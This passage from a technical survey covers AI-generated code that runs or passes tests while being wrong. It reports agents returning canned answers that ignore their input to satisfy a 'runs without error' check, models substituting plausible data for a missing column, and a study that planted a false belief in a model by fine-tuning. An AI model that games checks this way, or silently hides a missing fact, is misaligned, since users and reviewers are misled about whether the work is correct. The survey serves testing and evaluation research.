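| Made the alteration but got the padding length wrong | 402 |
| Dropped something because the altered grammar contradicted itself | 440 |
| Made only part of the alteration, for no apparent reason | 270 |
| Ignored the alteration and produced the standard format | 17 |
| Produced random strings | 106 |
| No working script | 3 |

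The 17 scripts that used the standard format are the clearest cases of fabricated semantics. They would be correct if the prompt had given the published grammar. The padding errors are harder to classify. With a 256-byte key and the common SHA-256 hash, the standard block needs 202 bytes of padding. If an alteration makes another field four bytes longer, the padding has to shrink to 198. A script that hard-codes 202 may reflect a false assumption that the padding length is fixed, or the model may have failed to recalculate it.

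I think the 17.5% figure is too harsh. No script can fully follow the 440 grammars that contradicted themselves, and the prompt told the model to ignore constraints that couldn't be satisfied. Excluding those cases, about a quarter of the scripts were faithful. The prompt also asked for a fallback that guaranteed some output, which helps explain why nearly everything ran, and the study used one small model on one format. Even so, the gap between 99.8% and about 25% is very large.

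Nearly all the unfaithful scripts produced varied messages, so a tester glancing at the output would have seen nothing odd. Morpheus, an earlier tool whose verdicts on which messages are valid are backed by a formal proof, had found 13 kinds of flaw in signature-checking software. The generated tests reproduced ten of them, including all five that allow forgery, and found one new discrepancy. Kozyreva and Hoque traced the three misses to unfaithful scripts. One of the missed flaws is accepting fewer than eight bytes of padding. If a script meant to produce short padding produces the normal amount, correct and faulty software will both accept the message, and the test won't reveal the flaw.

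### Code that never uses its input

Li, Petrovic and Park (2026), in *Bolo*, met an extreme version of code that runs without doing its job. Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, hosts millions of them, many without working code to run them. Bolo uses AI agents to write that code and keeps what works. Its basic check is whether the program runs without an error, and this simplified example would pass:

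```python
def classify(text):
    model = load_model("review-sentiment")
    print("Running inference...")
    return {"label": "positive", "score": 0.98}
```

The function never gives `text` to the model. Bolo therefore has a further check, HalluVer, which reads the program without running it and builds a data-flow graph, a map of which values can influence which others. Let *M* be the intended model, *x*′ the input after any preparation, and *y* the final output. The program must meet three conditions:

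1. *m* = *f*(*M*). A loading function *f* from the model library loads the intended model.
2. *z* = *q*(*m*, *x*′). A computing function *q* from the same library applies the loaded model to the input.
3. *z* ⇝ *y*. The graph contains a path from the result *z* to the output *y*.

The example fails the second condition. A program that loads the wrong model should fail the first condition. HalluVer recognises *f* and *q* from a prepared list of library functions, so it can wrongly reject a program that uses functions not on the list.

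The conditions still admit a lot. This version meets all three:

```python
LABELS = ["positive", "negative"]

def classify(text):
    model = load_model("review-sentiment")
    scores = model(text)
    return {"label": LABELS[scores.argmax()]}
```

If the model's first score stands for "negative", every answer is reversed. Data flow shows that the scores reach the output, but it doesn't show what they mean. An image program could also meet the conditions while supplying the colours in the wrong order, because the conditions allow any preparation of the input. They also require only that a suitable path exists, so a program could meet them and still return a canned answer from an exception handler every time it runs.

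HalluVer flagged 210 of 1,797 programs that ran without errors, and a human expert confirmed 138 of them as faulty. Half of the 72 false alarms were for programs that the check does not yet cover. The expert also read 210 programs that had passed and found one that should have been flagged. Li and colleagues report that the check catches 98.5% of faulty programs in one group and 100% in another, but the 100% figure is based on a review of 119 of the 1,197 programs that passed in that group. The unreviewed programs could include up to about 30 faulty ones.

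Li and colleagues call all of this hallucination, but a program that prints a canned answer need not result from a false belief. The agents had to produce something that ran without an error, and ignoring the input makes that easy. Bolo's design includes tests with known answers for each task to catch reversed labels, but the reported experiments did not yet cover these tests.

### When every sample makes the same mistake

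One popular way to find errors without knowing the right answer is to have a model write several programs for the same task and see whether they agree. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, put this on a firm footing. If two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong. Let *E* be the probability that a randomly drawn program is wrong on a randomly drawn input. The probability that two programs disagree can't exceed the probability that the first is wrong plus the probability that the second is, so

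P(disagreement) ≤ 2*E*.

Any disagreement therefore proves that *E* is above zero, as long as each input has only one correct output. If a task allows several correct outputs for an input, two correct programs can disagree.

Agreement among a model's programs does not prove that they are correct. Suppose a share *p* of the programs contain the same mistake and the rest are correct. All ten programs in a sample then contain it with probability *p*¹⁰. At *p* = 0.5 this is about 0.1%, so the programs will almost certainly disagree. At *p* = 0.9 it is 35%, and at *p* = 0.99 it is 90%. Comparing programs is therefore less reliable the more consistently a model makes the same mistake.

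Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on the MBPP and HumanEval problems, with ten programs per task and 1,000 inputs. Disagreement between the programs revealed 69% of the tasks with errors on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. On tasks without any disagreement, the programs still gave wrong outputs 19% of the time on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. Ambiguous task descriptions may account for some of these wrong outputs. Sampling more programs helped, but even with 50 per task, checking for disagreement between GPT-4o's programs missed 19% of the MBPP tasks with errors.

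*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) shows how persistent a mistake can be in larger tasks. Four models, working as agents, tried to fix 50 real bugs in five Python projects, with five separate runs per bug. A run succeeded if its patch (the proposed change to the code) passed the project's tests. If an agent submits a patch in all five runs and all five are wrong, Mehta calls this a silent semantic failure.

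| Model | Runs with a patch | Runs that fixed the bug | Bugs with five wrong patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

For most bugs, a model succeeded either in all five runs or in none. One bug was in the astronomy library Astropy, which silently converted a certain kind of array when a user added it to a table. The correct fix was to remove the conversion, but in all five runs Claude kept it and added a warning about a future change. GPT-5 misinterpreted the bug in the same way, so a check for disagreement would have found the same interpretation in all ten runs.

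Mehta overstates the evidence in describing the wrong patches for a given bug as nearly identical. Their average textual overlap was between 0.18 and 0.39, depending on the model, where 1 means identical. Mehta compares this with 0.01 for patches to different bugs, but two patches to the same bug usually edit the same file, whether or not they are correct. The Astropy case and the all-or-nothing results are more convincing. Many of these failures are misread requests rather than fabricated semantics, but comparing samples misses them in the same way.

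Asking models to state their understanding of the bug before editing made little difference. Claude's success rate went from 65.2% to 64.8%, and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. When GPT-5 had to write a failing test first, its rate was 44.0%. Using a second model helps less than one might hope because the models tend to fail on the same bugs. GPT-5 failed silently on 19 bugs and Llama on 33, and Mehta's overlap figure implies that 17 bugs were in both groups, compared with the 12 or 13 expected by chance. Every model failed to fix the same eight bugs in every run.

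### What can catch a false belief

Documentation can quickly settle many of these questions. NumPy's manual gives the default for `std`, and Python's gives the unit for `sleep`. But the behaviour has to be documented, and the meaning of a column in a company's own database may not be. The manual also has to match the installed version, and somebody has to think of looking, because `np.std` raises no error to prompt them. A model can also invent documentation. In one of the tests by Dasu and colleagues, a request included the false assumption that certain 64-byte writes reach all of a processor's cores at once. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B supported the assumption with an invented quotation from Intel's manual and built a data structure that relied on it.

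An independent reference implementation is a second program written for the same job. Comparing the two programs' outputs can reveal a false assumption in one of them, but not one that they share. Comparing `np.std` with its pandas counterpart, for example, would show that the results differ, though not which one the user wanted. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, tested whether programs share mistakes by repeating a famous 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of human programmers. The 48 programs, written by various models in three languages from the same specification, had all passed 200 screening cases. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures had been independent. They traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

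Comparison still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, average failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. A reference backed by a formal proof, such as the one in Morpheus, is stronger, although a formal specification can also reflect a false belief.

A tester who has no second program can check a property that every correct result must have. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so a function that computes length should return 5 for both (3, 4) and (5, 0), and `np.abs` doesn't. A signature block must be as long as the key, so a length check would catch most scripts with the wrong padding. The check only works if the right and wrong versions differ on the property. Doubling every order should double the total whether the program treats the amounts as cents or euros, so testing for this wouldn't reveal a wrong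 unit. Comparing the total with a bank statement would, because the statement comes from somebody who knows the unit.

Real data can expose a wrong assumption that nobody thought to question. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system with 4,286 unit tests. In one, a function looked for a file in three places, but the production system kept it somewhere else. The system ran without the file for five days. The tests passed throughout because their sample files followed the same wrong assumption. People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the system's actual output. Wu included only failures that the automated checks had missed, so the figure doesn't show that people are better than tests at finding errors.

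Real data helps only if somebody can recognise a wrong result. Most shopkeepers would question a total a hundred times too large. Reversed labels would show up as soon as someone tried a few obviously angry reviews. But a standard deviation of 2.83 looks just as plausible as 3.16, and more sensor readings won't make the mistake easier to see, because the two formulas' results get closer as the number of readings grows.

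## What a passed test suite shows

A test that expects a standard deviation of 3.16 will fail code that returns 2.83, but only a tester who knows which formula is right will write 3.16. The test also needs an input for which the right and wrong programs give different outputs.

Suppose a shop needs a function that counts how many prices are at most a given limit:

```python
def count_at_most(prices, limit):
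    return sum(price < limit for price in prices)

def test_count():
    assert count_at_most([3, 5, 8], 6) == 2
```

The function wrongly leaves out prices equal to the limit. The test's expected result is correct, since two of the three prices are at most 6, but the function still passes because none of the prices is exactly 6.

### Coverage, adequacy and oracles

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A function that takes two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, far too many to try, so testers have to choose a few.

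A test adequacy criterion is a rule for when to stop testing. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1975 paper by Goodenough and Gerhart. The simplest criterion, statement coverage, requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Branch coverage requires them to exercise both outcomes of every decision. The test above runs every line of `count_at_most`, and the function has no `if` statement, so the test satisfies both criteria but still misses the mistake.

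Mutation testing is more demanding. A tool makes many small changes to the program, producing variants called mutants, and runs the tests on each. If a test gives a different outcome on a mutant, it "kills" the mutant. Changing `<` to `<=` in `count_at_most` produces a mutant that survives, because both versions return 2. The survivor tells the tester that no test has a price equal to the limit. Suppose a language model fills the gap with this line:

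```python
    assert count_at_most([3, 5, 8], 5) == 1
```

The right answer is 2, but the line passes on the faulty program and kills the mutant, so the mutation score goes up. In this case the mutant was the correct program, which now fails the tests.

The new line has the right input and the wrong expected answer. The test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right, which here is the number after `==`. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting that answer from somewhere other than the program under test. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that for some programs, which she called non-testable, nobody has a practical way to do this, for instance because people wrote the program to find an answer they didn't know. One example is a week-long climate simulation, which nobody can check by hand the way they can count three prices.

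Hamidi and colleagues measured the two requirements separately. They say a test *triggers* a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one, and *detects* the fault if its expected answer also exposes the difference. They collected faulty programs written by five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and a large pool of model-written tests. From the pool they drew sets of tests that matched the whole pool's coverage or mutation score. These sets triggered 32.9% of the faults when chosen for statement coverage, 38.9% for branch coverage and 32.2% for mutation score, but they detected only 1% to 2%.

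The researchers deliberately kept hard faults. They started with 73,785 faulty programs, discarded 43,272 as too easy to expose and kept only the hardest one for each task and model. The detection rates therefore describe mistakes that would survive a first round of testing, which most mistakes would not. The gap between a third and a fiftieth still shows that the models often found a revealing input and then wrote down the wrong expected answer for it. When a model wrote the expected answers from the task description, without seeing the faulty code, detection improved by about 6.6 percentage points on average.

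### How much a pass should raise confidence

Bayes' theorem gives the value of a pass. Let *p* be the share of programs that are right before testing, and *m* the share of wrong programs that pass anyway. If every right program passes, then

P(right given a pass) = *p* / (*p* + *m*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose 700 of 1,000 programs are right and the tests miss 30% of the wrong ones. Then all 700 right programs pass along with 90 wrong ones, so about 89% of the programs that pass are right, compared with 70% before testing. Now suppose the tests are based on the same false assumptions as the wrong programs and miss 90% of them. Then 270 wrong programs pass, and only about 72% of the programs that pass are right.

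The formula doesn't include the number of tests. A hundred tests that all treat cents as euros can miss the same faulty programs as one such test.

Testing also changes which mistakes remain. Suppose half of the 300 wrong programs contain an invented name and the tests catch 90% of those, while the other half contain fabricated semantics and the tests catch 10%. Then 850 programs pass and 82% of them are right, but 135 of the 150 wrong ones rest on a false belief about a real function or the data. A reviewer who looks only for names that don't exist will find at most a tenth of the wrong programs that passed.

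### When one model writes both the code and the tests

Code and tests written by the same model can share a mistake in two ways. The model may copy the faulty code's behaviour into the tests' expected answers. Hiding the code from the model while it writes the tests prevents this, but the model may still rely on the same false assumption when writing both.

*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) studies the second by planting a false belief in a small model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to read "at most n" as "fewer than n", the mistake in `count_at_most`. The model then wrote tasks and programs to solve them, and the programs' outputs became the answer key for further training. At the start of one run, the key contained the misreading on all 431 tasks the researchers could check. After three rounds of training on such keys, the model answered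 correctly no more than 3% of the time on questions where the two readings differ. The figure was 23% to 58% when a copy of the model without the planted belief wrote the programs behind the key.

The first result follows almost directly from the design, as Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge, because running a program shows only what it does, not what it should do. The second is optimistic because they knew which copy was free of the mistake, and a programmer who asks a second model to write the tests doesn't. An independent program can also inherit a mistake from the task description. When the researchers asked for particular kinds of cases, the models sometimes wrote the misreading into the description, stating that "the cap itself does not count".

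The effect of seeing the code is easier to measure. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models solve problems from three collections and kept the solutions that ran but gave wrong outputs. Each model then wrote tests for its own faulty solutions, either later in the same conversation or in a new one that contained only the task description. Tests from the same conversation detected about 14% of the faults, and tests from a new conversation detected about 25%. Every model averaged above 95% line coverage in both cases, so a coverage report would not have shown the difference.

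Once a model had seen the code, adding the task description improved fault detection by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not raise detection to the level achieved from the description alone, and neither did asking the model to question its own tests. When asked to question its tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many as it did from the description alone, but they still detected fewer faults. Even deliberately vague descriptions without the code gave better results than clear ones accompanied by the faulty code.

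Generating tests in a new conversation is therefore worthwhile, but a pass still isn't strong evidence that a program is right. If 70% of programs were right and all the wrong ones were as hard to detect as these, a program that passed would have about a 73% chance of being right with tests from the same conversation and 76% with tests from a new one. Some of the faults that still escaped probably came from mistakes that the model made in both conversations, though Konstantinou and colleagues did not measure this. They excluded programs that crashed, so few of the faults were invented names that raise errors.

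*Coding Triangle* (2025) adds evidence that the main weakness of model-written tests is their expected answers. Models' solutions scored up to 40% higher on tests the models had written themselves than on the real tests. When the models supplied only random inputs and the expected answers came from correct solutions, the scores were at most 5% higher. The self-written tests did catch some mistakes.

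The faults in these experiments came from models. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) used real bugs by human programmers, in 318 methods from open-source Java projects. One method, `StringUtils.equals`, should treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters, even if Java stores them as different kinds of object. The buggy version called `String.equals`, which returns false unless both objects are strings. The programmer had used a real function as if it did more than it does. A model that saw this code wrote a test that wrongly required the result to be false when the method compared "abc" with a different kind of object containing "abc".

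The table gives averages over 11 models, two of which the researchers ran both with and without extended reasoning. In every row, the model's input also included the method's name, its parameters and the surrounding class.

| What the model saw | Tests that require the bug | Tests that expose the bug |
|---|---|---|
| The buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| The buggy code and a description written from it | 3.80% | 3.17% |
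| Only the description | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Neither | 1.62% | 2.52% |
| The corrected code | 0.46% | 8.51% |

The same model wrote the description and had to infer the method's purpose from the buggy code. The description helped only when it replaced the code. Stronger models were no safer, because models that wrote a larger share of bug-finding tests from corrected code also tended to write a larger share of tests from buggy code that pass only if the bug is present (a correlation of 0.72).

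The percentages in both columns are low, but a test that requires the bug is more likely to end up in the project, because it passes. A test that exposes the bug fails, and many test generators are built to repair or discard failing tests, on the assumption that the code is right and the test is wrong. That assumption makes sense for regression testing, which checks whether later changes break something, but it also means that tests that have found a fault are altered or thrown away.

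In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) put small artificial faults into 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept the faults that the projects' own tests missed but some other test could catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests needed the fault in order to pass, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, which made an ordinary call crash, and the generated test passed only if the call crashed.

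When someone later corrects such a fault, the test fails as if the correction had broken something. Between 83% and 91% of these tests still passed only if the fault was present at the end of the project history that Charoosaei and colleagues studied. Their simulation assumed that nobody reads the generated tests, which is pessimistic for projects like SciPy but realistic for a lot of code people now produce with agents.

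### Mocks that accept invented methods

The earlier `pay` function calls the invented method `request_manual_review` for payments over 10,000, and a test exposes it only by using a real card object. Such an object might charge somebody, so testers normally use a mock, a stand-in that imitates something the program depends on:

```python
from unittest.mock import Mock

def test_large_payment():
    card = Mock()
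    card.charge.return_value = "paid"
    assert pay(card, 20_000) == "paid"
    card.request_manual_review.assert_called_once_with()
```

This test passes even though `request_manual_review` exists only on the mock, because a Python mock creates any method when the program accesses it. The last line confirms that the program called the method. The test also covers the branch for large payments, so the coverage report won't show that branch as untested.

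The Python Basics Tutorial's *autospec* page gives the example of a mock that should allow `start` but also accepts `stort`. Mocks can also accept wrong arguments. *Use autospeccing for your mocks in Python*, by olzhasar, gives an example in which a program calls a download function without the web address it needs, and the mocked test still passes. A misspelt check can go unnoticed too. In the mailing-list thread *Typos in documentation*, a reader reported that Python's manual had `assret_called_once_with` instead of `assert_called_once_with`. The misspelling was deliberate, to show that a mock would accept the misspelt check as one more method and the test would then check nothing. Python has rejected that particular misspelling since version 3.5.

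Testers can prevent this by tying the mock to the real interface. If `Card` is the real class, they can replace `Mock()` with `create_autospec(Card, instance=True)`, which copies the names and parameters of `Card`'s methods. The call to `request_manual_review` then raises an `AttributeError`. A weaker option, `spec`, solves only half the problem, according to OpenStack's *Mock autospec*, because it checks that a name exists but not that the call fits the method's parameters.

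Autospec can falsely reject a real attribute that the class sets only when creating an object. It also doesn't check behaviour, because the tester chooses what the mock returns. If a test has `card.balance` return 12.50, but the real service returns 1250 because it counts in cents, every name is real and the test passes. Only a test against the real service, or a trial version of it, would reveal the unit.

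Coding agents often use mocks. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined over 1.2 million commits (recorded sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Some of the others probably also contain AI-written code, since programmers don't always record that they used an agent. Hora and Robbes identified mocks by words such as "mock" and "stub" in identifiers, and did not check whether the mocks were tied to real interfaces. So their figures show how often the risk arises, but not how often a mock hides an invented method.

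### Wrong patches that pass

Tests written by people who never saw the model's code avoid most of these problems. Benchmarks for coding models usually rely on such tests, but the tests still miss mistakes. EvalPlus, an early attempt to strengthen them from 2023, used language models and automatic variation of inputs to add tests to HumanEval and MBPP. Some solutions that had counted as correct then failed.

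Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied the same problem in larger programs. SWE-bench collects real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that came with the original human fix, which the model doesn't see. SWE-bench Verified is 500 of these tasks, which software engineers screened to remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

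Wang and colleagues took the 877 patches from three tools that had passed the benchmark's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human programmer edited while making the fix, so the researchers first ran each project's full test suite. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed because they had broken something elsewhere.

For mistakes that no existing test would catch, they built a tool called PatchDiff, which looks for an input on which the model's patch and the human's behave differently:

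1. It runs the project's tests and records which functions call the code that either patch changed. It selects up to ten functions that the existing tests call directly.
2. For each function, it gives a language model both patches and the relevant code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It requests ten versions and tries to repair those that fail with both.
3. It runs each promising test 20 times with each patch and discards tests whose results vary in a way that could be chance.

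PatchDiff found a difference for 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, because the human patch may do things that nobody asked for. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They could not decide about the other 51 because the original reports didn't specify the correct behavior. They estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, and that these had inflated the tools' scores by about six percentage points. The true share could be higher, since some of the undecided patches may be wrong and PatchDiff cannot find every difference.

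One of the wrong patches tried to catch an error called `SympifyError`, a name that was not defined in the file. No test caused an error that reached that line, though a linter could have reported the undefined name. Another patch addressed a false error about imaginary coordinates in SymPy, a mathematics library. It turned off the check in the mode where the false error appeared, which also removed the correct error for coordinates that are imaginary.

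People who maintain a project can judge things that no test specifies. In an experiment published in March 2026, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks and 47 of the original human patches, without knowing who had written each one. Most of the AI patches had passed the tests. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them, so the experimenters divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores. Without it, the gap was about 35 points.

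Only part of the gap consists of wrong programs. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't solve the problem, had bugs or broke other code, so they were false accepts by the tests. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't meant to check. The balance between these two kinds of rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches also failed at the main task. Claude Opus 4 hardly improved on acceptance, but many of its unaccepted patches had only quality problems, whereas its predecessor's patches would have failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality.

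The agents had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, no chance to respond to criticism. All five models are now old. The 24 points are the gap between passing the tests and being ready to merge. The 11% estimated by Wang and colleagues is closer to a false-accept rate, though for different tools.

### Right patches that fail

The earlier calculation assumed that every correct program passes. Suppose instead that the tests reject 20% of correct programs and, as before, miss 30% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 programs, 560 correct ones and 90 wrong ones pass, so 86% of the programs that pass are still correct. But 140 correct programs fail along with 210 wrong ones. Two in five failures are false alarms, and an agent that edits the code after every failure will often change code that was fine.

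OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a review of the 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. The review found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and another 5.1% had other problems.

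These 138 tasks were the most likely to be flawed, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, if all the unaudited tasks were sound. The maintainers in the March experiment looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, for 27 different tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a patch worth accepting. The sample was small and not random, but it suggests that flawed tests are much rarer outside the hardest tasks.

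One flawed task came from the linter Pylint. A user had asked for its diagram tool to read Python's type annotations. The human programmer who added this feature wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`. The tests import it by that name, but the name doesn't appear in the task description. A model could add the feature correctly without writing a function of that name, and still fail with an `ImportError` before any test checked a diagram.

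The error comes from the test, and the model's own code may contain no invented names. `get_annotation` doesn't exist in the old version of Pylint, just as `ensure_suffix` didn't exist in the order script. A model that writes `get_annotation` has either guessed the name correctly or remembers the original fix.

A model can pass a test suite by remembering details that the task description leaves out. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and in its written reasoning it correctly recalled that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1. A model with a sound solution but no memory of Django's release notes would have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description.

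The tests in these two tasks have the same problem as tests a model writes for its own code. The same person wrote the fix and the tests, and knew the new function's name. Because the code was right, this shared knowledge made the tests reject correct solutions rather than accept wrong ones.

When OpenAI had another model probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce details of some original fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced the lines that Astropy's programmers had removed to stop the library converting arrays in tables, along with the comment above them. This appears to be the same bug that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got wrong in all five of its runs in Mehta's experiment. Evidently, one model may have been trained on a fix that a related model cannot use.

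OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after auditing the new benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed that 200 of them were broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and a separate group of engineers confirmed 249 (34.1%).

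The flaws again included tests that demanded unstated details, as well as descriptions that pointed to the wrong behaviour. Some tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. The agents gave this as the problem for 4.1% of the tasks, while it was the engineers' most common choice for 9.4%. The two reviews differed most on this flaw, so it was evidently harder to agree on than the others.

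The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on these tasks, more than the share that either review considered sound. The agents judged 72.6% of the tasks sound, so even a model that solved all of those must also have passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Tasks whose tests check too little could account for 4.1 points of that, which leaves at least 3.6. By the engineers' count, the same calculation leaves 5 points. On those remaining tasks, the models met requirements that the description had left out or contradicted. They may have worked out these requirements from the surrounding code, guessed them or remembered them, and a pass doesn't show which.

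## Repairs that remove the error and keep the falsehood

A coding agent rarely has to get a program right at the first attempt, because it can use the checks in a loop:

1. The agent runs the program, a type checker or the tests.
2. If no error appears, it stops and hands over the code.
3. Otherwise it reads the error, edits the code and returns to step 1.

The loop ends when the error is gone, even if the edit hasn't corrected the false belief behind it. Willison's argument depends on the edit doing both.

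*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line agents, found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Visible errors were about as common in failed runs, so the outcome depended on how the agent responded. The most wasteful response was to keep making plausible repairs aimed at the wrong cause, which lasted a median of 21 steps.

### Three ways to stop an error

Suppose a shop keeps its orders in this table:

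| order_id | amount | shipping | status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5 | paid |
| 2 | 60 | 5 | refunded |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | paid |

A model has to add up the sales, leaving out refunds, and writes:

```python
def net_sales(rows):
    return sum(float(row["amount"]) - float(row["refund"]) for row in rows)
```

The table has no `refund` column, so Python stops with `KeyError: 'refund'`. From this the agent can learn that its belief about the column was false, but not how the shop records refunds, or whether it records them at all. Each of the following edits stops the error:

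| Edit | New code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the belief | `sum(float(row["amount"]) for row in rows if row["status"] != "refunded")` | 140 |
| Delete the operation | `sum(float(row["amount"]) for row in rows)` | 200 |
| Substitute something that runs | `sum(float(row["amount"]) - float(row["shipping"]) for row in rows)` | 180 |

Only the correct edit needs a fact that the error message doesn't contain. An agent could find that fact by printing a few rows, if it thought to. The other two edits take less work, and either one removes the error that showed something was wrong. A test with no refunded orders in its sample would catch the substitution but not the deletion.

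The agent could also write `row.get("refund", 0)`, so that the code uses zero when the column is missing and returns 200. The lookup then no longer raises an error for the invented name.

Some error messages are more helpful. For example, the TypeScript compiler suggests `color` for `colour`. But the suggestion is a guess based on spelling, so it works for a misspelt name and does little when a model has misrepresented how the data are organised.

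### A column that did not exist

Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that makes risk models for lenders, tested this situation for a January 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum. A short Python program used a column called `index_value` that its table didn't have. Twiss gave the problem to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and told them to return only code. No edit could supply the missing data, so the best a model could do was point out that the column was missing or help find out why.

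GPT-4's answers were mostly helpful, but GPT-5 used the row index instead of the missing column in all ten trials. The program ran and produced meaningless numbers, because by default the row index only numbers the rows.

GPT-5 did this in all ten trials, so its true rate with this prompt was probably above 69%. Testing more tasks would be much more informative than running more trials, because Twiss used only one task and it was an awkward choice. Someone who writes `index_value` may want the row index, so GPT-5's guess was more reasonable than subtracting shipping costs instead of refunds. The instruction to return only code also discouraged the models from explaining the problem, although they could still have written code that stopped with a clear message.

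OpenAI has since replaced these models, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current ones. The experiment shows that a newer model can handle a missing fact worse than an older one, but not that newer models are worse in general.

### How many repaired programs are right

Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran a much larger repair experiment, also on older models. They gave o3-mini about 5,500 programs that had raised an error, each with its error, and asked it to repair them. The table shows the results for the programs that GPT-4 wrote.

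| | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran before repair | 76.8% | 57.0% | 79.6% |
| Ran after repair | 85.3% | 67.5% | 82.6% |
| Correct before repair | 47.7% | 35.2% | 46.0% |
| Correct after repair | 49.3% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Correct, out of those that repair got running | 19% | 76% | 40% |

The last row follows from the others because o3-mini repaired only programs that had failed. On the 1,000 problems of DS-1000, it got about 85 more programs running, but only 16 of them were correct, compared with 62% of the programs that had run without repair. Invented features fell from 8.1% of the remaining errors to 1.9%. Counting only error messages would therefore make repair look much more successful than it was.

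DS-1000 is the least favourable of the three sets, though. On ODEX, the programs that o3-mini repaired were correct more often than those that ran without repair. Across all six models, the figure in the last row ranges from 12% to 19% on DS-1000, from 40% to 76% on ODEX and from 37% to 55% on BigCodeBench. Many wrong operations on a table still return a table, which may be why repairs to DS-1000's data-science programs so often ran but gave a wrong answer.

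Not every wrong program in that row keeps the original falsehood, either. In some, o3-mini may have corrected the invented name properly and left an unrelated mistake. The scores are the same in both cases, so someone would have to read the edits to tell them apart. On DS-1000, fewer of GPT-4's programs ran after o3-mini repaired them with warnings from Mypy or Pyright than after it repaired them without warnings.

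### Where the missing fact comes from

A newer experiment separates the effect of error messages from the effect of trying again. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs to answer 30 questions from the databases of Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. One question was about the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates. The model answered each question three times under four conditions. An answer counted as correct only if the program ran and chose the right data, values and unit.

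| What the model received | Ran | Correct | Wrong, out of those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the dataset's name | 78.9% | 27.8% | 64.8% |
| Also a description of the dataset | 76.7% | 51.1% | 33.3% |
| The description, and up to two repairs with error messages | 100% | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| The description, and up to two fresh attempts with no error message | 96.7% | 76.7% | 20.7% |

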